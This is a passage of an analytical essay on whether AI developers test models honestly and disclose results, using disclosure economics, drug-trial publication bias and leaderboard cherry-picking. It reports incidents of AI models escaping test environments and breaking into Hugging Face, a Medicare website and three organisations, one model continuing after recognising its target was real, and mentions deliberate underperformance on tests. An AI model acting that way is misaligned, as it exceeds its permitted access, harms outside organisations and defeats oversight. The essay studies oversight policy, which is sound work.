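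Companies may also learn more if they have to publish less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers what the public should be told when outside evaluators work inside a developer. At one extreme, the public would not learn that an assessment had taken place, which might make developers more willing to host one. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same trade-off. The developer would still receive the evaluators' full findings, so it could no longer claim ignorance, but nobody outside could tell whether it had acted on them.

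Protecting outsiders who test released models would make it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of the models' problems, even if the developer didn't consent to the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting good-faith testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, provided they disclose problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this now by publishing clear permission to test.

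### Why developers test anyway

One objection is that developers need the results themselves, because a company can't fix its model without knowing how it behaves and will lose customers if the model fails. The example of a firm that could remove a danger for 50 supports this objection, since the firm would pay up to 15 for a test even if it had to publish the result.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 support the reply. In July two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, states that each model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their test environments. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

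Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model had not met the company's safety requirements. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. A company that wanted only to avoid bad news would not have run the safety tests or announced the cancellation.

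But the case is weak evidence of how companies behave when few people are watching. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the July break-in, and outsiders are much more likely to hear about a release that a company cancels after testing than about a test it chose not to run. The break-in also gave OpenAI a direct reason to care, because a model that escapes its controls endangers the company's own systems and its relations with everyone the model attacks.

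A company's interest in testing is probably strongest for faults like these and for everyday errors that annoy customers. It is weaker when a model works well for paying customers but could help one user in ten million make a weapon. The company has little commercial reason to spend weeks finding out whether that is the case, and even less if it must publish the results.

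## When a developer keeps results to itself

Even a developer that runs every test can defeat premise 4 by withholding the results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies would often publish bad results even without a legal duty to, because buyers would assume the worst about a company that published nothing. Economists call this unravelling. If unravelling worked well for AI, regulators would have little need to require developers to disclose results.

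### How silence gives a bad result away

Suppose five developers have tested their medical chatbots for safety, and the chatbots scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. A hospital that wants to buy one knows these scores but not which chatbot got which score. It pays more for a safer chatbot, and it values each chatbot without a published score at the average for that group.

1. If nobody publishes, the hospital treats every chatbot as a 50, so the developer with 90 does better by publishing.
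2. The four silent developers now average 40, so the developer with 70 publishes.
3. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes.
4. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
5. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and the hospital can work out its score.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesman reports, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that bears on the buyer's decision. Milgrom meant such models to cover regulated firms and their regulators too.

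The same reasoning applies to vague statements. Milgrom suggested that a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. If a developer reports only that a model falls below a danger threshold in its system card, a sceptical reader could assume that the model falls just below it.

Unravelling depends on four conditions:

1. Developers can withhold results but cannot falsify them.
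2. Outsiders know that the developer has results.
3. Publishing costs the developer little.
4. Outsiders assume the worst about a developer that publishes nothing.

Outsiders can only partly check for falsified results. They can rerun some tests once a model is public, but none on a model that never leaves the company, and METR had to accept several of OpenAI's assurances without verifying them. Penalties for false statements would help, and Milgrom mentioned truth-in-advertising laws as one reason a salesman might not lie.

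### When outsiders can't tell whether results exist

A developer can prove that it has a result by showing it, but it cannot easily prove that it has none. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. According to Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, one of them starts from the same problem, that managers cannot easily prove they have no information. This problem also lets firms with bad results pass for firms that have not tested in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

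Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer has a test result with probability q. Developers with a score below some threshold t stay silent. An outsider who hears nothing is dealing with one of two kinds of developer:

- one without results, which has a probability of 1 − q and an average score of 1/2
- one hiding a result, which has a probability of q·t and an average score of t/2.

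Weighting the two averages by their probabilities gives the score that outsiders should assign to a silent developer:

[(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q·t]

A developer that scores exactly t gains nothing either way, so this value must equal t. Rearranging gives

q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

| Chance that a developer has results (q) | Developers stay silent below (t) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
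|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

If 50 of 100 developers have results, about 21 hide a bad one. Outsiders treat these developers as scoring 0.41, twice their true average. If 90 have results, about 22 hide one, so the extra testing does not reduce the number of hidden results, even though outsiders think far less of a silent developer. The number drops only when nearly every developer has results. If 99 do, about nine hide one.

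A known duty to test therefore makes a developer's silence more informative, even if the law does not require anyone to publish. This works only if outsiders believe that developers comply, and a public register of completed tests, without the results, could help persuade them. The duty doesn't help with tests it doesn't cover. If a developer's staff discover a danger through an unusual experiment of their own, outsiders don't expect a result, so they don't hold its absence against the company. Courts face the same difficulty when they draw adverse inferences from missing evidence.

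Inconclusive tests can also help a developer hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. It finds that a seller who knows the product is poor will stay silent, and the buyer cannot tell whether the silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Tests of AI models are often inconclusive, so a developer could do the same even when everyone knows it has tested. To prevent this, a rule would have to make developers report their inconclusive results too.

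### When publishing is costly or the audience is trusting

Publishing can hurt a developer, for instance by helping its competitors. In Smith's version of the model, when everyone has a result and publishing causes a loss of c, measured on the same 0 to 1 scale as the scores, developers who score below 2c stay silent. A loss of 0.1 silences the bottom fifth, and a loss of 0.5 silences everyone, including the safest.

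Outsiders may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the extreme case where outsiders infer nothing from silence and assume an average score of 0.5, half of all developers can profitably stay silent, even when everyone knows they have all run the tests.

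The need for feedback can be hard to meet in AI safety. A regulator that deals with the same few developers every year might learn what it means when they withhold results. A hospital that buys one chatbot probably won't. For rare dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, nobody may find out which silent developers were hiding something until the harm has happened.

Some buyers have never heard of the danger. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single company whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient. Some customers know about the ingredient and wonder how much of it there is, while others don't know it exists. Anything the company publishes for the first group may reach the second and put them off, so the company discloses less often when more of its customers are unaware. Similarly, few hospital managers would think to ask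 whether a chatbot behaves differently when it recognises a test, and a developer has little reason to raise the subject.

### Missing system cards and the "Right to Warn" letter

Three developers released important models in 2025 without the expected system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a card about three weeks later, saying it had considered the first release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

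Google said before publishing the model's card that it had tested the model for safety, and an adviser to xAI said much the same about Grok 4. Outsiders therefore had good reason to think that results existed, so in theory withholding them should have hurt the companies. Yet people used both models. They may have trusted the companies, or cared more about how well the models worked than about misuse by strangers. A late card is also weak evidence of a bad result, because a company in a hurry to launch may not have finished writing it.

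Employees know what results exist, so they could tell outsiders when a company is hiding some. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Gizmodo Australia's *Medibank heads to Court over Data Breach* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of various risks. They wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves.

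A month earlier, reporters had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and would change the agreements. OpenAI answered the letter by defending its safety record and agreeing that debate about the technology was important.

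The signatories said little about particular results, so outsiders still could not tell which company was hiding what. Giving employees more freedom to speak might change that, but theory suggests that leaks can also encourage secrecy. Schaefer (2022) studied managers whose private information may leak. More frequent leaks make bad news harder to hide, but they also make investors more willing to believe, when no leak occurs, that there was nothing to leak. Managers who think they can keep a secret therefore have a stronger reason to stay silent.

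### The Medicare portal

In a 2026 incident in Australia, outsiders had no reason to suspect that the evidence existed. Services Australia, a government agency, ran a website that published statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards to research public spending on medicines. When the model could not get the data it was looking for, it broke into the website and read files that were not public.

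The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released in November. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) gives the date the public found out.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The model breaks into the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
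| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the website offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 23 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, makes it public in New York |

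OpenAI emailed an Australian government agency 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. For roughly the first 55 days, OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but apparently hadn't looked at it. A duty to disclose known incidents would not have shortened that period, though a duty to monitor test runs might have. For the other 29 days, OpenAI knew about the break-in and did not tell the Australian government.

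Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026), he accepted that the company had waited too long and should have told the people affected at once. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". His answers imply that OpenAI had wanted a fuller picture before it told anyone. That wish was reasonable, but anyone else could still have used the weakness during those 29 days.

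OpenAI also published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September but left this incident out. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to OpenAI's new reporting policy, which puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

In Dye's terms, Australians put the chance that OpenAI had such evidence at about zero, so its silence carried no information. Unravelling also needs an audience that can punish silence, but OpenAI's model had no customers, and the Australian government was not a buyer it might lose. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) reaches a similar result for dangers that a firm discovers after a sale. If the firm isn't liable for the harm, it has no incentive to warn customers, even when a warning would let them avoid the danger. A duty to warn or strict liability gives it a reason to warn them once the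 expected harm is large enough.

The notice was hard to judge. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but Infobae later reported that credentials were among the things the model consulted. Services Australia could check its own logs for what the model had done on its server. But only OpenAI had the record of the model's reasoning, which might explain why the model continued after the website blocked it.

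### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it could reach after discovering that its models had broken into their systems. It had searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and found three break-ins the next day, the earliest from April. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published the findings on 30 July.

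By then, the evidence had existed for up to three months. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the break-ins, and that the company admitted it could have done more to review its logs. A firm cannot disclose results it has not read, and one that would rather not know them has a reason not to review its files.

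Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left a connection open. This explains why the models attacked real targets at first. The explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was probably real and continued anyway. Outsiders had Anthropic's summary but not the transcripts, so they could not easily judge how much weight to give each part of the explanation.

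The timing of Anthropic's search resembles unravelling between rivals. Once OpenAI had reported a break-in during its tests, other developers knew that outsiders would wonder whether their test logs contained similar events. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI similarly found the Australian incident while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews. If a developer has reported nothing since, outsiders can't tell whether it searched and found nothing, found something and hid it, or never searched.

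OpenAI and Anthropic both published bad news about themselves, which the simple models have trouble explaining. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. Both companies had similar reasons, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack on its systems and anyone Anthropic notified could have gone to the press. These incentives are probably weaker for a bad test result that has harmed nobody and that no outsider could discover.

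### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Developers have at least four respectable reasons to withhold evidence: trade secrets, misuse, security and privacy.

A report on a model's safety can help competitors. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose release reduces the value of the firm's future cash flows. Smith points out that the effect of a disclosure depends on what competitors learn. A developer gains by publishing good news that discourages its rivals. If the news helps them, for example by showing them a cheap way to filter dangerous material out of training data, the developer may keep even a good result quiet. Some of the safest developers would then be silent, so silence would be weaker evidence that a model is unsafe. But a developer can usually publish its model's score without revealing the method that produced it.

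The risk of misuse is the strongest reason for withholding details. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a nerve agent would be useful to anyone who wanted to do the same. Disclosing only that the model can help is less dangerous, although a criminal might use that information to choose a model.

Security can justify a delay in telling the public. If OpenAI had published the weakness in the Medicare website before Services Australia took the site offline, others could have exploited it. But security does not justify withholding the news from Services Australia, the only party that could repair the site.

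Privacy matters most for records of real users' conversations, but test records can contain personal or confidential data too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model read several hundred rows of a company's live database. A developer can often remove such data or leave out the victims' names, as Anthropic did.

### Telling a regulator in confidence

Each of these reasons mainly concerns what the public, including competitors and criminals, would learn. A developer could avoid most of the problem by telling a regulator in confidence, as it could with the existence of an internal-only model. If confidentiality cut the cost of disclosure from 0.1 to 0.02 in Smith's model, only developers scoring below 0.04 would stay silent, rather than all those scoring below 0.2. A regulator with the power to inspect a company's test records would also be harder to mislead about whether results exist.

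The public would depend on the regulator to read the evidence and act on it, but governments have their own reasons for keeping quiet. Eight days after OpenAI's email, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the incident unless both sides consented. Officials had reason to want the repairs finished first, but they were also worried about publicity. Albanese's announcement came 13 days after the email and about eight days after the website went offline.

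A regulator could withhold the sensitive details and still publish facts such as which tests a developer had completed, whether the model had passed, and whether any incident had affected another organisation. Outsiders would then know that results existed, which is the condition that fails most often in the AI cases. They still could not check how the regulator had interpreted them.

Confidential disclosure also has to reach the right government. A report to American officials about the June break-in would not have protected the Australian website unless they had passed it on. Even the government that owned the website took until 19 September to tell its AI Safety Institute, because staff had treated OpenAI's email as a report of an ordinary security fault and rated the impact as low.

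## How a developer can shape the tests it reports

Premise 4 can fail in a third way, because a developer that tests its model and publishes true results also decides how to run the tests. Suppose a company wants to show that its new model could not help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Its staff have to decide:

1. which risks to test
2. which version of the model to test
3. how much effort to put into elicitation
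4. whom to compare the model with
5. what counts as a pass
6. when to stop testing
7. which runs to report
8. how to word the conclusion
9. how much other material to publish with it.

Each decision about a test has several defensible answers, and the staff often know which one would suit the company. The results can therefore be too favourable even if nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose the staff check every alarming result for mistakes but accept the reassuring ones. They will correct only the mistakes that made the model look dangerous, so the final results will understate the danger even though every correction was right. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a review of 445 AI evaluations, which found that papers often claimed more than their evidence supported.

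### Choosing the risk, the test and the model

The company could test its model with multiple-choice questions about biology, or ask it to work out why a real experiment failed. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models have quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice biology tests and now clearly beat human experts on them. One popular set, WMDP, often resembles a science quiz, possibly because its makers designed it to help models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. If the company's model gets nearly everything right, the company can fairly say that a quiz doesn't measure laboratory skill, but it then needs a harder test to rule out the danger.

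A regulator could take this choice away by setting a fixed list of risks and tests. But the list would miss dangers nobody had thought of, and the developer might be the first to notice an unusual ability in a new model.

Who pays for a test can matter too. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A month later OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the set and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open. It also said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding some back as a check. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused its access, but before the disclosure readers had no reason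 to ask whether it had. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out conflicts of interest and the type of access the evaluators had. If companies had to disclose funding, readers would know when to be careful, though not whether the money had affected the results.

The company also chooses which version of the model to test. In April 2025, Meta's model Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. People who used the public model did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* suggests this may be because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The website, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules for models that appear there before their public release. Its April 2026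 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

A regulator could require the same for safety tests, but it would need another rule for later updates. It would also have to decide whether the safeguards should be on during the tests. The virus test measures what an ordinary customer could get out of the model when the safeguards are on, and what a thief who stole the weights could get when they are off.

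### How hard to try

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the FrontierMath problems, compared with the quarter OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had probably used a more powerful setup and more computing power, and the set of problems had changed between the two tests. A company has good reason to bring out a model's best performance when advertising its mathematical ability, but it has a reason to try less hard when testing the model for dangerous abilities.

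*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argues that Anthropic brought out too little of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability on at least one test, and probably on more. Anthropic had claimed to show that the model could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that outsiders can't measure the gap between a model's tested and actual ability because companies don't share enough information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case.

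A minimum standard of elicitation would narrow the gap. For example, a rule could require developers to use at least as many attempts and tools, and as much computing power, in danger tests as they use when they advertise the model. Users may still discover a better technique after release, and ordinary prompting won't reveal a model's abilities if it deliberately does badly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, thinks this is possible in current tests of whether models could misbehave without anyone noticing, and that the models probably recognise these tests.

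### Comparison groups and pass marks

Suppose the company's model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Beginners with an internet connection score 25, biology graduates 38 and specialists in viruses 60. The company could truthfully report that the model is far below specialists, is about level with graduates, or scores 60 per cent higher than beginners. Since the company wants to know whether the model would help a beginner, the comparison with beginners matters most.

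A developer could also compare its new model with its previous one. If each model scores four points more than the last, no single release seems to add much risk, but after ten releases the score has risen by 40 points. Fixing the comparison group in advance and using the same one for every model would prevent this, but it would not ensure that the people in the group were typical or tried hard.

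Next, the company has to decide which results would count as dangerous. OpenAI published results from four biology tests for o3. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the model scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, but were not there yet. It may have been right, since answering questions is easier than growing a virus, but it did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it.

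Google's report on its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) models shows why it matters whether we judge a model by its average attempt or its best one. On tests of AI research skills, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human baseline on average, but in two cases its best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts. Google judged that the model was below the company's danger threshold, but it published both results, so readers can disagree. The right measure probably depends on the danger. The best attempt matters for an attacker, who can run a model a hundred times and keep the code that works, while a beginner who can't tell good laboratory advice from bad will get something closer to the average.

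### Changing the pass mark afterwards

The best evidence about pass marks that change once the results are in comes from medicine. Before running a trial to support a new drug, American companies must give the FDA a plan for collecting and analysing the data. They must later submit the results using that method, whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles.

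| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently positive. The FDA judged 51 per cent of all the trials positive. In 11 of the published trials, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the main outcome named in the trial plan. Nine of the articles on those trials left that outcome out, and two put a more favourable one ahead of it.

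Turner and colleagues also measured how much better patients did on the drugs than on placebos, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). The difference was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all 74 trials, 0.37 in its data for the trials that reached a journal, and 0.41 in the journal articles. So about 0.06 of the exaggeration came from missing trials and about 0.04 from the way articles reported the rest. The researchers could not tell how much of the bias came from the drug companies and how much from journal editors.

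The articles could not mislead the FDA, which already had the plans and the patients' data. Later rules required companies to register trials from 2005 and to report their results from 2007. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47 per cent, against 11 per cent for the older drugs), and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. These figures are rough because there were so few trials. The newer trials were about three times as large, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

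An AI developer could similarly register its comparison group, pass mark and number of runs before testing. But a drug trial needs patients and takes months, so a company can't easily run one in secret first. A developer can often run an AI test in an afternoon, look at the result, and then register a plan that it knows the model will pass. Registering plans before training ends would make this harder, as would automatic logs of every test. Registration doesn't make a poor plan good, though, and even a good plan may stop making sense when a new model does something unexpected. The developer then has to be free to change the plan, as long as it does so openly and explains why.

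### When to stop

A developer that publishes every result can still gain by choosing when to stop testing. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a firm that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good, and a regulator that wants to approve only good products. Both see every result as it arrives, so the firm can only decide whether to continue the research.

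Suppose 60 of 100 AI systems are safe, testing is free, and the regulator will approve a system once the evidence makes it 90 per cent sure that the system is safe.

1. A developer applies as soon as the evidence reaches 90 per cent, because another test could only put its approval at risk.
2. Below 90 per cent it keeps testing, so every developer of a safe system gets there eventually.
3. The regulator interprets the evidence correctly, so nine in ten of the systems it approves are safe.
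4. Since all 60 safe systems win approval, the regulator approves about 67 systems in total, including nearly 7 of the 40 dangerous ones.

About one dangerous system in six still gets through, even though nobody has lied or hidden anything. If the regulator committed in advance to 99 per cent, developers would have to keep testing, and on average fewer than one dangerous system would get through.

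This result can reverse when research is expensive, because a firm that faces a strict standard gives up sooner if early results are bad, and so abandons some good products. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society does better if the firm chooses when to apply. They also find that both sides lose if the regulator commits to nothing and keeps asking for more evidence. A regulator that can commit should announce a somewhat more lenient standard than it would otherwise insist on, because the firm will then do more research.

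Most AI tests cost far less than a drug trial, which favours a strict standard fixed in advance. The exceptions are studies in which beginners spend weeks in a laboratory.

Unlike a drug company, a developer can easily change its product between tests. If the model fails the virus test, staff can train it to refuse those questions and run the test again until it passes. They may have removed the danger, or only taught the model to pass that test. A regulator could find out which by asking questions the developer has never seen, but it would have to keep writing new ones, because a question stops being secret once the developer has the model's answers.

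### Which runs to report

Test results vary by chance, so a developer that runs a test many times can report the result it likes best. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and withdraw them after seeing their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4.

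If all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would still differ by chance, and the highest would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. To see how much chance matters on Arena, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error suggest a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

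In *Our response*, Arena's organisers correctly replied that a gap of this size is ordinary statistical noise, but a company exploits that noise when it picks its best score. The organisers put the gain at only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. Their figure fits the same arithmetic, because more votes mean less noise. They also objected to a simulation in the paper that suggested gains of 100 points. The objection seems fair, since the result depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen, and another passage of the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for twice as many variants. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

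Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena still lets companies test variants privately and withdraw them, although it now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. These new votes remove the luck from the score, but the company keeps what it learned from many private tests about the questions visitors ask and the answers they prefer.

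A company testing for dangerous abilities would want to report the lowest score. Suppose a score of 50 or more counts as dangerous, the model's true score is 55, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 5. A single run has a 16 per cent chance of scoring below 50. The chance that at least one run scores below 50 is 58 per cent with five runs and 99 per cent with 27.

These figures assume that each run is independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so luck adds less to the best score. In their examples, 27 related variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Since outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before a claim lost statistical support.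 One leaderboard claim lost support at just three variants, while another kept it under every adjustment they displayed. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the next on a well-known leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even if the company had tried only one variant.

A regulator that doesn't know the number of tries could therefore ask for a wider margin. If models had to score below 40 instead of 50, a model with a true score of 55 would have less than a 4 per cent chance of passing at least once in 27 independent runs. But a model with a true score of 45, which is below the danger level, would pass a single run only 16 per cent of the time.

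Even if developers must report every run, somebody has to decide which of their staff's frequent informal tries count and which runs to discard as faulty. Clinical trials have the same problem with patients who drop out. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a review of antidepressants that found published analyses mostly left these patients out, although regulators require analyses that include them. With the raw transcripts, an AI regulator could judge for itself whether a discarded run was faulty.

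### Wording the conclusion

Suppose a company asks its model ten times for a complete method of growing a virus, and the model fails each time. The company could write that the model "cannot" do this, that it found no evidence that the model can, or that the model failed ten times out of ten. Only the last describes what happened. The failures don't show that the model cannot do it, because a model that occasionally succeeds can easily fail ten times in a row.

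*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* mainly argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results, which often look strong, without explaining why they indicate safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three models released in 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of up to 23 things that readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Between them, though, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so most of the checklist is practical.

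A checklist makes omissions visible, but a company can describe a weak test completely and still draw too strong a conclusion from it. To prevent this, the company would have to state before testing what it would conclude from each possible result.

### Burying the evidence

A company can also publish everything and leave the reader to find the part that matters. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when American agencies write environmental rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything interested parties submit, but doesn't require them to keep it short or clear. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can send letters, reports, objections and appeals until the agency's staff can't keep up and groups with less money drop out, so it may not need to persuade its opponents. Wagner calls this "information capture"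 and thinks it can happen even when nobody intends it, because everyone has reason to send too much rather than too little.

Among other reforms, Wagner suggests that courts trust an agency's decision more when different sides have participated vigorously, and that agency staff get time early on to develop a policy without pressure from interest groups. An AI regulator that licenses models could use a simpler remedy and refuse to start its review until the developer submits a short summary linking each claim to its evidence. The developer would still choose what the summary includes, so the regulator would also need the full files.

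Those files can be very large. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins, and one person spending ten minutes on each would need about 13 years of full-time work to read them all. A regulator who read 500 at random would almost certainly find a problem that occurs in one run in a hundred, but would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding one that occurs in one run in ten thousand. Software that searches for suspicious transcripts could cover every run, but it might miss kinds of misbehaviour that its makers hadn't expected.

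### Sceptical readers and rival parties

Courts and regulators often have to rely on people with something to gain. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this is safe, assuming the decision-maker can verify any evidence it receives. One interested party can be enough if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which facts matter and what the party wants. Such a regulator would notice that the company had compared its model only with specialists, and would assume the worst until it saw the scores for beginners. If the decision-maker is less sophisticated or less well informed, adding a competing party does not generally solve the problem unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

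Real decision-makers may fall short of this ideal. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which some people played researchers who could manipulate the choice of a sample, and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve the research. The researchers behaved as theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, but the evaluators departed significantly from the theory.

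Competition works best in something like a lawsuit, where each side can supply evidence the other leaves out. Demougin and Fluet (2007) note in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* that this can fail when the parties don't always have all the evidence. Before an AI model's release, usually nobody with an opposing interest has access to the model. Rival developers might want to expose a test that flatters the model, but they lack access too and may use the same methods themselves.

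An independent team with access to the model could repeat the company's tests, use a different comparison group and try harder to bring out dangerous abilities. It would catch lucky runs and generous scoring. But if it only repeats the original test, it will repeat any fault in the design. For example, if it reruns a quiz on textbook biology, it will learn no more than the company did about whether the model could help a beginner in a laboratory.

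## What AI laws require developers to show

Most AI safety laws enacted by late 2026 require developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing dangerous models. They rarely require developers to convince anyone outside the company that a model is safe before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding, because it requires developers of the most capable models to test them and lets officials examine them. The laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on the developer's plan.

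### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

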